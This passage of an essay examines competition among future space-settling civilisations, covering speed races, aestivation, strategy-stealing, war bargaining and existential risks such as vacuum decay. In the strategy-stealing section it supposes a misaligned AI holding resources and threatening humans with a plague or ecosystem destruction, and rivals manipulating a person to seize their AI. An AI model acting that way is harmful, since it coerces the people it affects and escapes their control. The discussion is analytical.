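If the Eudaimonians spread a trillionth more slowly than the Locusts, they never fall far behind, because the region either can reach is limited. The universe is expanding, and galaxies beyond about 15 billion light years recede so fast that nothing sent from here can ever reach them. With unlimited room, the difference would matter. After a trillion trillion light years, the Locusts would be a trillion light years ahead and would long since have cut the Eudaimonians off.

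A larger difference in speed does matter, because a civilisation that was 1% slower would be about 150 million light years behind by the time its rival reached the edge. The Eudaimonians therefore have to copy anything that gives the Locusts a real advantage, including burning whole star systems for a little extra speed.

Shulman accepted this. If burning one system early on would win 50 systems that would otherwise go to the Locusts, the Eudaimonians should burn it, because they end up with more room for happy lives. (If both sides do this, neither may gain anything, as in any negative-sum race.) But as the universe fills up, there is less left to win. Once burning a system would win only half a system, the Eudaimonians would keep it, and nobody has a competitive reason to burn the last systems.

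The instruction also has to survive billions of years of copying. Living things mutate, but computers can store several copies of the same data and compare them. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of an error falls to about three in a trillion, and with five copies it falls to about one in 10¹⁷. Very few Locusts would then arise by accident for selection to favour.

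Hanson agreed, in a comment on Shulman's argument, that patient settlers who held much of the early frontier could end up with much of the unburned resources. They would first have to compete as hard as everyone else, and begin using a system only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. Hanson said this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Designers who want patience can build it into a probe more easily than they can find it in a person. Shulman thought they might want it, because the first launches would need huge resources, and few people would support a project that only made more probes.

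### What speed costs

Shulman's figures for the resources the instruction would require are guesses. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calculated how fast a civilisation with perfect technology could travel and how many resources that would use up.

Suppose a civilisation has a mass *R* of material. It makes a share *f* of this into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them. Physicists describe very fast objects with a number called *γ* (gamma), the total energy of the moving object divided by the energy contained in its mass when at rest. At *γ* = 1 a probe is standing still, and at *γ* = 2 its energy of motion equals the energy in its mass. So

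energy available = (1 − *f*)*Rc*²

energy needed = (*γ* − 1)*fRc*²

where *c* is the speed of light. If the civilisation uses all the energy, the two are equal and *γ* − 1 = (1 − *f*)/*f*, which simplifies to

*γ* = 1/*f*

The speed of an object is *v* = *c*√(1 − 1/*γ*²), so

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²)

| Share made into probes | *γ* | Speed | Time to travel 100 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 44% of light speed | 229 years |
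| 50% | 2 | 87% | 115 years |
| 10% | 10 | 99.5% | 100.5 years |
| 1% | 100 | 99.995% | 100.005 years |

Reducing the share from 10% to 1% leaves a tenth as many probes and saves about six months on a journey of a century.

Other problems arise at lower speeds. A probe needs fuel to stop at its destination. Even with an ideal engine that turned its fuel entirely into light, a probe arriving at *γ* = 2 would have to weigh at least 3.7 times as much as its payload, and at *γ* = 10 almost 20 times as much. With a fusion engine, it would have to weigh about 64,000 times as much at *γ* = 2. The thin gas between the stars also hits the probe as radiation. At *γ* = 2 it delivers 46 kilowatts to each square metre of the probe's front, more than 30 times the strength of sunlight near Earth. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about *γ* = 12, though a long, thin probe could go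 faster.

Sandberg expects the pursuit of speed alone to use up only a tiny part of the resources settlers could reach. A civilisation at the practical speed limit has no use for more launch energy, and reaching that limit takes little energy. The material within reach grows with the cube of distance, so settlers who need a thousand times as much energy can gather it from a region only ten times as wide. By Sandberg's figures, the mass of one solar system, converted perfectly into energy, could send at least 5,000 tons of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 96% of light speed.

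The first of two exceptions is a journey so dangerous that most probes fail. If a probe faces an average of 20 collisions on the way, any of which would destroy it, only about one in 485 million will get through. Settlers might then launch enormous numbers of probes, as Hanson's frontier settlers do. Sandberg's rough calculations suggest that shielding could protect probes from most interstellar dust at moderate speeds, but estimates of the number of larger objects differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

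The other exception is a race between rivals who have both reached the speed limit. Neither can go faster, but either can send more probes to get more chances of winning. This can use up any amount of resources.

### A slower group that arrives first

In Sandberg's simplest case, two groups start from the same place at the same time with the same technology, and differ only in their resources. The group with more resources wins everything by sending the same probes to the same places, but faster. The other group could concentrate on a few targets, but a rival that noticed would do the same and still win, so the weaker group needs either secrecy or a better plan.

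In an example from Sandberg, a better plan lets the poorer of two groups win a race to a place 200 light years away. The richer group starts with 80% of a solar system's resources, travels at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 55% of light speed, so travelling there directly would take 361 years. But if it first spreads through nearby space and collects material there before launching, it arrives after 214 years.

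By Sandberg's formula, the best time to stop gathering is after about 12 years, when the group has roughly five solar systems' worth of material and can travel at almost 99% of light speed. It would be too slow if it gathered for less than 7 years, and would leave too late if it gathered for 40.

The calculation assumes that the group can use new material immediately. Armstrong and Sandberg earlier estimated a delay of about 40 years. Adding that to the 214 years gives 254, so the richer group wins after all. In a race across millions of light years, a 40-year delay would make almost no difference. Sandberg also says the richer group made a major strategic mistake, because it could have sent faster probes to the same nearby systems and claimed them first.

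This is moderately good news for the Eudaimonians. Stopping to develop a system doesn't necessarily put them behind, and over long distances it's the best way to get ahead. But they have to use that time to gather energy for the next launch, so they still have to postpone happy lives.

### Would using resources early waste nearly all their value?

Sandberg still sees a danger in leaving settlement unregulated. Once colonies are too far apart to enforce rules on one another, bad rules or none could lead to enormous waste. Sandberg warns in particular that using resources too early could reduce what they yield by a factor of 10³⁰.

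That number comes from Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. Whatever a civilisation values, they assume, it will probably need computation to get it. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is a constant of nature. Computers can in principle avoid most erasures by working in steps that they can run backwards, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors and to clear memory.

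The coldest surroundings widely available in the long run are the radiation left over from the early universe. It is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in roughly 1.4 trillion years it will cool to a minimum temperature about 10³⁰ times lower. The same energy would then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced aliens may be sleeping until then. They call this aestivation, the hot-weather equivalent of hibernation.

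On this view, settlers who used their energy now because they feared losing it would waste almost all its value. Settlers would wait only if they had resolved their internal disputes and could hold their territory, and Sandberg and colleagues assume both.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the physics is wrong. Their objection is that a computer doesn't have to release its heat into the background radiation. Imagine a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine running between them can power the erasure of bits, with the resulting disorder going into the cold rock, until both are at the same temperature. The total number of bits it can erase is

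(*S*max − *S*) / ln 2

where *S* is the rocks' present entropy, a measure of disorder, and *S*max is the most they could have with the same energy. The temperature of the background radiation doesn't appear in the formula, so the rocks are worth as much today as in a trillion years. The present universe is full of hot stars and cold matter that a civilisation could use in this way.

Bennett and colleagues find that waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Until then, it can build large containers, trap some of the background radiation and use that as another cold store. Their objection removes most of the penalty for impatience, but the containers give a civilisation slightly more reason to seize as much matter as possible, even matter that is useless as fuel.

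The objection looks right about the universe as it is now. Bennett and colleagues say Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised the original argument fairly. They reproduce that argument's result in a model where the energy store can do work but can't absorb disorder. They admit that their model is simple too, and that a more realistic treatment of the background radiation might undermine both sides' conclusions. *Slysh haloes* (2026), a paper about detecting the waste heat of alien computers, still treats the benefit of waiting as disputed.

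Hurrying would still be wasteful. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson points out that a computing step uses less of this resource when it runs more slowly, roughly in proportion to its speed. A civilisation that ran its computers a thousand times faster than it needed to might therefore get only a thousandth as much done in total. That loss would be serious, but far smaller than a factor of 10³⁰.

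The dispute matters to Shulman's contest because the Eudaimonians might not be able to guard a system for trillions of years. In that case, Shulman suggested, they could quickly use its resources for computation instead. This would preserve almost none of the value if the 10³⁰ figure were right, but it could preserve much of it if Bennett and colleagues are right, depending on how much of a hurry the settlers were in.

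### Copying a rival's strategy

The Eudaimonians keep up by doing whatever the Locusts do. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption applies the same idea to competition between humans and AI. Suppose an AI with bad goals controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans form 99 groups, each as capable as the AI, then by symmetry each of the 100 competitors should expect about 1% of the long-run influence, which would leave humans as a whole with about 99%.

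Christiano gives eleven ways this assumption could fail and concludes that it isn't really true, but is close enough to be a useful starting point. The most important is that humans may not know how to build capable AI that pursues their goals, in which case they can't copy an AI's strategy of building better AI. Another is that people also want to enjoy the present. If an AI with 1% of all resources invests everything in the future and humans invest a tenth of theirs, the AI makes about 9% of the total investment.

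Carlsmith thinks goodness could still be at a disadvantage even if everyone had AI that faithfully pursued their goals. One obvious reason is that people who refuse to lie or enslave others can't copy a strategy that depends on lying or slavery. Carlsmith adds that a century of success for liberal states is a small sample, and that some untried form of tyranny might be more competitive.

Humans are also fragile, so an AI that wants only paperclips can threaten to release a plague or destroy the ecosystems people depend on. Christiano suggests that, in an extreme case, people could go into storage until the danger passed, though most would hate this. Probes that carry instructions but no people would not have this weakness, so it matters most before settlement begins.

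Persuasion might favour simple aims, such as making the universe as complex as possible, because people could be easier to win over to them than to anything subtle. A rival can also use persuasion to take control of an AI told to do whatever a particular person wants, by changing that person's mind. The person could avoid this by talking to almost nobody, but few people would accept such a life.

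A civilisation can also fall behind by taking time to reflect before it expands. Suppose one civilisation thinks for a thousand years about what to do with the universe, while a rival in the same solar system launches at once and travels at the same speed. The rival arrives everywhere a thousand years earlier. Over a billion light years, the first civilisation could make up the delay by travelling one part in a million faster, but not if both are already travelling as fast as possible.

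Shulman's plan largely avoids the problem, because the probes can leave first and carry out orders sent later, so the civilisation can do its thinking while they are in flight. The plan requires everyone to agree on who may send the orders, and the probes must be able to detect forged ones.

Besides locusts, Carlsmith's list includes rivals that don't care whether their descendants share their values. A civilisation that does care has to work to keep its values from drifting.

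These disadvantages matter less while people with good values are the majority because, as Christiano notes, a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad instead of copying it. Stopping the minority is much harder once its probes have left.

### Will competition keep shaping values?

If every civilisation could compete equally well whatever it valued, competition would stop changing values, and the future would reflect the values of whoever was powerful at the start. Whether this happens depends on how easily agents can pass on their aims.

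Competition may keep shaping values because some values help their holders win, as a love of work helps Bostrom's workaholic uploads. The usual answer is that a sufficiently intelligent pleasure-lover will see this, work just as hard for now, and enjoy the resources it gains later. But that plan works only if whoever controls those resources later still wants the same things.

Exact copying preserves a civilisation's aims as long as nobody needs a better design. A civilisation that is still improving its AI must also check that each new mind has the old aims. A rival that will let any successor hold power can skip the checks. If both sides adopt a better design every century and the careful side spends one year of each century checking, the checks take about 1% of its time. That is ten billion times the trillionth that Shulman allowed for carrying an instruction.

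A lineage that never checks its successors may grow quickly, but its descendants will have less and less in common with it. Countries whose colonies broke away have sometimes had enormous influence through them, though not always the influence they wanted. Selection might therefore favour moderate checking, enough to keep some resemblance between generations but not enough to keep values fixed.

If so, the plan to expand first and live well later becomes much less reliable. The same process would also wear down fixed bad aims, since a lineage of paperclip-makers would find it just as hard to keep its original goal. People might do better to create successors whose own lives would be worth living than to send out machines instructed to become good in ten billion years.

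Shulman's instruction is safest at technological maturity, when designs can no longer be improved and probes can copy themselves exactly. A race that starts earlier favours whoever is willing to risk using new kinds of minds. Both sides in the debate could therefore be partly right, since competition could shape values strongly during a technological explosion but hardly at all during later expansion into space.

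### How much would rivals burn near the speed of light?

Wei Dai argues in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* that the assumption fails for a more basic reason. The symmetry argument requires a fixed total, so that one side's gain is always the other's loss. His example is a game in which A and B can't both win, but can both lose.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
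|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button. Pressing it gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same choices, and pressing the button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

B would press the button, because 60% of 3 is 1.8 and 50% of 3 is 1.5. A knows this, so it values passing at 60% of 2, or 1.2. It values pressing at 1.8 and surrendering at 2, so it surrenders. Nobody presses the button and nothing is wasted, but B wins for certain because A cares what happens if it loses and B doesn't. A can't become indifferent to losing in the same way without changing what it values.

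In the discussion that followed, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the total isn't exactly fixed but thought it was nearly fixed for people who care mainly about the long run and have solved AI alignment. He believed that a tiny fraction of the available resources could launch a vast number of probes at almost the highest possible speed, so burning more resources would gain little. He offered this as a best guess he had not looked into seriously.

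The energy needed to go faster grows without limit near the speed of light. Wei Dai first replied with an AI-written argument that a race would therefore use up nearly everything. But each further increase in speed takes more energy and gains less, which gives racers good reason to stop. Another participant made this objection, and Wei Dai accepted that the AI-written argument was inconclusive, but answered that a side could still gain by sending more ships.

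Wei Dai then gave a small model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns an amount *c* of what it owns, and its share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total burned:

A's final holding = (0.5 − *c*A) + *c*A / (*c*A + *c*B)

A should keep burning resources until the last bit it burns gains it an equal amount of the new galaxy. If both players do this, each burns 0.25, half of what it started with. They split the new galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each, when they could have had about 1 each by burning almost nothing.

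The result depends on how much extra effort helps. In the model, a player who burns twice as much as its rival gets two-thirds of the new galaxy instead of half. If burning twice as much raised its share only from 50% to 50.2%, a similar calculation would have each player burn just 0.5% of what it owns. Using more resources to gain speed near the limit is probably more like this second case. Using them for extra probes is like the first if each probe has the same chance of arriving first, as in Sandberg's lottery. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether sending more probes still helps once burning more for speed no longer does.

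Greenblatt also expected rivals to negotiate to avoid such waste, since he thought extreme locusts were unlikely. That is plausible, but as Wei Dai's button game shows, a deal can avoid all waste and still leave the more caring side with less.

### The physical facts that matter most

The length of a single journey may matter as much as its speed. In the worst case, settlers burn everything they reach except in the last set of systems, beyond which there is nowhere left to go. If they cross the reachable universe in equal steps, only the outermost shell survives.

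| Steps from the centre to the edge | Matter that survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If settlers expand in long steps, most of the matter is in the last shell, and even reckless settlers can't waste much of it. They could waste nearly everything if the steps are short, and selection would have many more generations to favour them. Wei Dai suggests that probes might not be able to travel more than about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, which would probably mean hundreds of steps.

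Sandberg's figures suggest fewer stops. Because the universe is expanding, a probe launched once at half the speed of light can get no farther than about 4 billion light years. If it stops every billion years to regain its speed, it can reach 7.5 billion. Stopping constantly would add only 0.2 billion. Each stop also needs only enough energy for one probe and perhaps a few spares, so settlers would have little reason to use up the galaxy they stopped in.

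The race also depends on how quickly settlers can extract a star's energy. If they have to wait for it to burn naturally, over millions or billions of years, the front will be far away before they have much energy for catching up. Most stars would then be useless in the race and would be left intact. If settlers could instead turn matter rapidly into energy, perhaps by feeding it to small black holes, every colony could join the race almost at once.

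Astronomers could reduce some of this uncertainty by measuring the dust and grit between stars and between galaxies, but nobody can yet test the engines or the black holes. The estimates also all assume that settlers can keep what they claim. Eudaimonians who stopped racing in order to enjoy a system would gain little if the next fleet could take it from them.

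## Wars that could destroy every side

Whether the next fleet would attack depends partly on what its owners could get without fighting. War destroys lives, weapons and often the thing in dispute, so both sides would gain if they could agree in advance on the result a war would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats the central puzzle about war as what stops rivals from finding a deal when they know that fighting is wasteful.

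### Why rivals fight when a deal would be better

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war. More generally, A's share *x* has to satisfy

*p* − *c*A < *x* < *p* + *c*B

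where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*A and *c*B are the two sides' costs, all as fractions of the prize. The distance between the limits is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

As Assadi notes, secrecy is one reason rivals fail to reach a peaceful deal. Suppose A has hidden weapons, and B thinks A's chance of winning is only 35%. B then expects 55 from fighting (65 minus 10 in losses), so it will leave A no more than 45. A knows it can expect 50 from fighting, so no split satisfies both. A could show B the weapons, but that might help B counter them. Just claiming to have them would prove nothing, because a weak A would make the same claim.

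Rivals can also fail to avoid war when neither has any secrets. Suppose both know that B's chance of winning will soon rise from 40% to 80%. After that, B can expect 70 from fighting, so A will get at most 30. A can expect 50 from fighting now. B would be willing to promise A 50 permanently, since B would keep 50 instead of the 30 it expects from an immediate war. But B would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger, and A knows this, so A attacks. Fearon argues that such wars happen because rivals can't make binding commitments, and that a rival's rise doesn't explain them by itself.

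B might still be able to pay A in advance if B grows slowly enough. Suppose the prize is a stream of income, of which 60 arrives before B becomes strong and 40 afterwards. B can give A 55 of the early income, which is more than the 50 A expects from war even if A gets nothing later, and B keeps 45. But if B grows so fast that only 10 arrives before the change, A can get that 10 and at most 28 of the rest. That total of 38 is less than A expects from war, and B has nothing else to offer.

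A technological explosion could produce changes of this size within a few years. In Davidson's growth model, the leader's share of output rises from 60% to 93% in just over three years. If each side's chance of winning matched its share of output, the follower could expect 30 from fighting immediately and at most 17 from a later deal. If both sides grew exponentially at the same rate, this reason to attack would disappear.

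Some prizes also change the balance of power, as in Assadi's example of a country that could use its new resources to demand more later. Powell (2006) argues that conflicts over such prizes, wars to stop a rising rival and wars to gain the advantage of striking first all involve the same basic mechanism.

Suppose A and B in the example are evenly matched, but whoever attacks first has a 55% chance of winning. Each can then expect 45 from a surprise attack, so the range of acceptable splits shrinks from 40–60 to 45–55. If attacking first gives a 75% chance of winning, each can expect 65, so no division of 100 will satisfy both.

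More destructive weapons can make a preventive war less likely. If each side lost 25 in a war instead of 10, A would expect only 35 from attacking the rising B and might get as much as 45 by waiting. Nobody with anything to lose would choose a war that was certain to kill everyone. The danger comes from rivals who misjudge how destructive a war would be, or who believe that a quick enough attack will prevent retaliation. A ruler whose army is made up of machines might also see the losses from war as small, which would narrow the range of acceptable deals again.

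### Does settling space make war more likely?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make humanity less safe. As Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* explains, Deudney starts from what scholars of international relations call anarchy, the lack of a higher authority that can settle disputes and enforce the result. Independent colonies would extend anarchy beyond Earth and add new weapons. Anyone who can steer asteroids could aim one at a planet. A stony asteroid one kilometre across, hitting at 20 kilometres a second, would release about 65,000 megatons of energy, over a thousand times as much as the largest bomb ever tested.

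Some of the danger is much closer. *An Inflection Point for Space*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports a Pentagon official's view that a conventional war is most likely to turn nuclear through the United States and China attacking each other's satellites.

The Space Review, which is more critical of Deudney, accepts that the threats are horrendous but argues that strong settlements near Earth could allow some people to survive some disasters that would otherwise kill everyone. That is an advantage, provided that the settlements don't cause those disasters.

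The philosopher Phil Torres, drawing on Deudney's work, extended the argument to interstellar settlement in a 2018 essay for Nautilus. Torres expects settlers on different worlds to become different species, through natural selection and, much faster, through changes they make to their own bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and politics would also diverge, and some might not believe the others were conscious. Each would find it hard to tell a neighbour's defences from preparations for an attack, and would arm itself in response. Scholars call this the *security dilemma*, and it can push even peaceful neighbours towards war.

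On Earth, governments keep the peace between people who don't trust each other. Torres doubts that any government could do this between stars. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 82 years to reach the star Gliese 581, and news of its arrival would take another 20 years to come back. Threats of retaliation might not work either, because the victim of an attack might never learn which of perhaps billions of civilisations had launched it. Torres concludes that settling the universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely.

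The security dilemma explains why neighbours arm themselves, but Fearon's account shows that it doesn't explain why they can't find a deal that both prefer to war. Distance could be part of the reason. Observers 20 light years away see a civilisation as it was 20 years ago. If its industry doubles every year, it is now about a million times larger than it looks, and neither side can easily prove its present strength to the other. Once growth stops, old information is nearly as accurate as new information, so the period of rapid growth is much more dangerous than the billions of years after it.

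Milan Ćirković's *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) replies directly to Torres. Ćirković, an astronomer, argues that human aggression is a product of natural selection, which advanced minds would leave behind. This is the weakest part of the reply. Fearon's A attacks B only because B is growing, without any aggressive feelings. Elsewhere in the paper, Ćirković also predicts that machines devoted to building spaceships would displace machines devoted to making paperclips, which means selection would still act on advanced minds.

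Other parts of Ćirković's argument are more convincing. Torres wrote of weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take at least tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, more than would be released by converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns into energy. This rules out weapons that work by scattering stars, but an attacker could kill a galaxy's inhabitants without moving its stars.

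Ćirković also points out that minds will diverge on Earth whether or not anyone leaves, and that enemies on one planet can reach each other far more easily than enemies on different planets can. If diversity leads to war, the argument supports suppressing diversity at home, which Ćirković finds repugnant. Staying on Earth might also be unsafe, because if aliens exist and are as warlike as Torres expects settlers to be, people confined to one planet would be an easy target.

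The case for fearing war looks stronger within the solar system than between the stars, because rivals would be close together and might be growing at very different speeds. Ćirković thinks it naive to fear that a colony on Mars would lead to deadly conflict, since signals within the solar system take only minutes or hours, which is quick enough for diplomacy. But laser beams would travel just as fast, and *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes Deudney's warning that beams from giant lasers might cross the inner solar system in about the time missiles now take to cross the Earth.

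### A million chances to end everything

War is not the only danger that grows with the number of settlements. Suppose there are a million of them, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance every year of triggering a disaster that destroys all the others, on purpose or by accident. If the chances are independent, the probability that civilisation survives for 1,000 years is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(1,000,000 × 1,000) ≈ 37%

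A single settlement with the same yearly risk would have a 99.9999% chance of surviving, but the million settlements have only about a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that a disaster of this kind is almost inevitable if civilisation spreads without extremely effective government. (Stone later explained that "probably" in the title meant just over 50%.) Possible disasters include self-replicating machines that hunt down civilisations, and hypothetical "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter on contact. Stone suspects that the person most likely to cause such a disaster would be someone trying to end enormous suffering by destroying everything.

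Having many settlements also protects against local disasters. The philosopher Toby Ord replied to Stone with a simple model that includes both effects. In his model, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle empty planets, so civilisation ends only if every planet fails in the same century or one of them destroys all the rest.

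| Settled planets | Risk to all civilisation per century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

Ord chose the figures arbitrarily, and different ones would put the safest number of planets far from six. Whatever the figures, though, each additional planet adds as much danger as the last but soon adds almost no protection as a backup.

The risk depends on the number of independent actors capable of triggering the disaster, which could be much smaller than the number of settlements. If only one settlement in a thousand had the means, the million settlements in the first example would have a 99.9% chance of surviving 1,000 years. Ord suggests that most settlements could consist of robots, or of people living in virtual worlds from which they can't affect anything outside. Population may matter less than the number of governments, because a well-run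 star system can restrain its most reckless citizen.

### Are the risks independent?

A commenter on Stone's essay objected that the calculation treats uncertainty about the laws of physics as a series of independent random events. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the disaster is physically impossible and a 50% chance that each settlement has a two-in-a-billion chance of causing it each year, which averages to one in a billion. The million settlements then have a 57% chance of surviving 1,000 years instead of 37%. More importantly, their chance never falls below 50%, however much time passes.

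Stone's answer was that a civilisation needs complete security, but may never be able to tell whether it is completely secure or has only been lucky. In the example, those who survived 1,000 years could raise their estimate of the chance that the disaster was impossible from 50% to 88%. But only survivors could do this calculation, and the same problem applies to humanity's record of past wars.

If every settlement ran the same AI system and it made the same decision everywhere, a million settlements would pose about as much risk as one. Another commenter saw this as a possible solution, but one that would sacrifice the variety that makes having many settlements attractive. A single flaw in the system would also appear everywhere at once. War links settlements in a worse way, because one settlement that builds a terrible weapon gives its neighbours a reason to build one too. Treating the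 settlements' risks as independent could therefore understate the danger.

### Could anyone destroy the vacuum?

The most extreme candidate is *vacuum decay*. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. If it isn't, a small region could drop into a lower one, and the change would spread outwards at almost the speed of light. Inside that region, different physical laws would apply and atoms as we know them could not exist. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* says that, on current estimates, this is extremely unlikely to happen by chance. A race for resources would add to the risk only if someone could cause the decay.

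Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists and cosmologists whether our vacuum could decay, and 20 replied. On average they gave a 45.6% chance that it could, but their answers split three ways. Seven people answered between 70% and 95%, mostly because the best current theory of particles predicts that the vacuum could decay. Another seven answered 10% or less, often because they expect that theory to fail at such high energies. The other six said 50%, and many of them meant that nobody can know.

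The physicists then estimated the chance that unlimited technology could reliably trigger the decay, assuming the decay is possible. Eleven of the 20 said 0%. Several argued that if anything could trigger it, the heat of the early universe or the many violent natural events since would already have done so. Five said 90% or more, arguing that a determined enough civilisation could do whatever physics allows.

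Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8% for this second question, but that doesn't fit their own breakdown. Five answers of at least 90%, one of 50% and one of 10% would bring the average of 20 answers to at least 25.5%. Neither average is very informative, because almost all the answers are close to one extreme or the other.

The argument that physics sets the only limit has a weakness. Lukas Finnveden, replying to Stone, pointed out that physics can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter. The argument that nature would already have done it also has a weakness, because technology makes many things that nature never did.

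Respondents who thought someone could trigger the decay suggested tools such as a particle accelerator as wide as the Sun. If it takes a machine of that size, very few actors could build one, and their neighbours would have a good chance of noticing. The danger would then be much lower than the calculation for a million settlements implies. If a method exists that needs few resources, the calculation might be about right, and no defence could help, because a bubble moving at almost the speed of light would arrive with almost no warning. Even then, the bubble could never reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe had already carried out of range.

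### Holding a star system is easier than taking it

Most of the other disasters depend largely on whether there is *defence dominance*, meaning that resources are much easier to hold than to seize. Self-replicating killers, for example, would end a civilisation only if they could beat its defences.

Ćirković expects defenders of a star system to have an overwhelming advantage, though he notes that nobody has seriously studied the strategy involved. They know the territory, their supplies are nearby and they can concentrate their forces, while an invader has to bring everything across light years of empty space. He makes an exception for rivals with very unequal technology but thinks such a gap is unlikely between branches of humanity. That is hard to accept during a technological explosion, when a few years' lead could be decisive.

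Distance also gives defenders warning, but less against faster attackers. If a fleet leaves a star 10 light years away at half the speed of light, defenders can see the launch 10 years before the fleet arrives. At 87% of light speed, the warning shrinks to about 18 months, and at 99% to about five weeks. A laser beam gives no warning, because it travels as fast as the light that would reveal it.

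Finnveden argues that defenders can dodge. A weapon that works over such distances has to concentrate its energy on a tiny area. An attacker 10 light years away sees the target as it was 10 years ago, and the beam takes another 10 years to arrive. If a space habitat changed its speed by one metre per second during those 20 years, it could end up roughly 630,000 km from where the attacker expected it, about 50 times the width of the Earth. Planets can't dodge like this, so people living on them would be much easier to hit than people spread among many small habitats.

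Stone disagreed, arguing that countries built over centuries could now be destroyed in an hour, and that a machine able to study its target's defences and redesign itself would eventually find a way through. Stone now leans towards defence dominance too.

Separating conquest from destruction resolves part of this dispute. An invader who wants to use a star system has to slow down, land and keep the place intact, while an attacker who only wants to wreck it can let a probe hit at full speed. At 87% of light speed, every kilogram would strike with the energy of about 21 megatons of TNT. So a star system could be very hard to seize and still fairly easy to ruin, in which case defence dominance would keep its owners from being robbed but not from being killed.

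Defenders can make invasion even less attractive by threatening to destroy what the invader wants. Suppose a system is worth 100 to an invader who has a 90% chance of winning and would spend 20 on the war. The invader expects to gain 90 − 20 = 70. If the defenders can ruin four-fifths of the system before they lose it, the expected gain falls to 18 − 20 = −2, and the invader does better to stay away. Ćirković adds that billions of undefended stars would usually be available instead, at least until settlers had claimed nearly all of them.

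Such a threat has to be believable. An invader could offer to spare everyone who surrendered an undamaged system, and defenders who cared about their own lives might accept. The defenders could hand the decision to a machine that would carry out the threat regardless, but a false alarm might then cause it to destroy their home.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk personally estimated an 80% chance that defence dominates, while Finnveden said only that the chance of attack having the advantage is below 50%. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence will win. Unlike the yearly risks above, the commenter's remaining 20% would not build up over time or with the number of settlements, because it mostly reflects uncertainty about a single set of physical facts. The commenter allowed for one exception to defence dominance, since vacuum decay might let an actor with very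 few resources destroy everything.

### Rivals who are hard to deter

This assumes that each side dislikes war, and Fearon notes that the puzzle disappears for states that enjoy fighting "for its own sake". Suppose B, in the first example, enjoys war so much that it counts as a gain of 15 instead of a loss of 10. B then expects 40 + 15 = 55 from fighting, while A still expects 50. The two demands add up to 105, but there is only 100 to divide. A deal is possible only while B's enjoyment is worth less than the 10 that A would lose.

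Locusts could be rivals of this kind. Carlsmith observes that nobody could negotiate an end to an arms race with locusts who love building weapons. The threat to burn a star system would also fail to deter them if they were happy to see it burn, no matter who burned it. Defenders would have to rely on being able to win.

Many locusts would still respond to losses. One that wants to consume as much as possible over billions of years has a reason to avoid wars that would slow it down, and to take undefended stars first. If its neighbours can reliably destroy its fleets, it may leave them alone while there are other resources to consume. This would give the defenders time, but they would eventually have to face a rival that had grown by consuming everything they left unclaimed.

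The threat of retaliation can't deter someone who wants to destroy everything to end suffering, because that person sees their own death as part of the plan. Others would therefore have to stop them from getting the weapon.

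## Three ways to stop a race: world government, agreements and strong defence

Unlike stopping one person from building a weapon that could destroy everything, stopping a race usually requires power over all the rivals, because anyone who drops out alone falls behind. Assadi describes three conditions that could keep competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that help their users win but almost nobody wants. Separate powers could agree not to use those practices. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its rivals and live as it liked.

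Without any of these, Assadi finds it hard to see what would prevent an evolutionary future, the kind that almost nobody would have chosen.

### The chance that all three are missing

Assadi's argument leads to a simple formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ *g* × *a* × *d*

Here *g* is the probability that there is no world government, and *a* is the probability that there are no strong agreements if there is no world government. The last factor, *d*, is the probability that defence has no strong advantage if the other two safeguards are missing.

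Assadi doesn't put numbers into the formula. As an illustration, if each of the three probabilities were 50%, the result would be 12.5%. For three equal probabilities to give a result below 1%, each would have to be below about 21.5%, which shows how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility.

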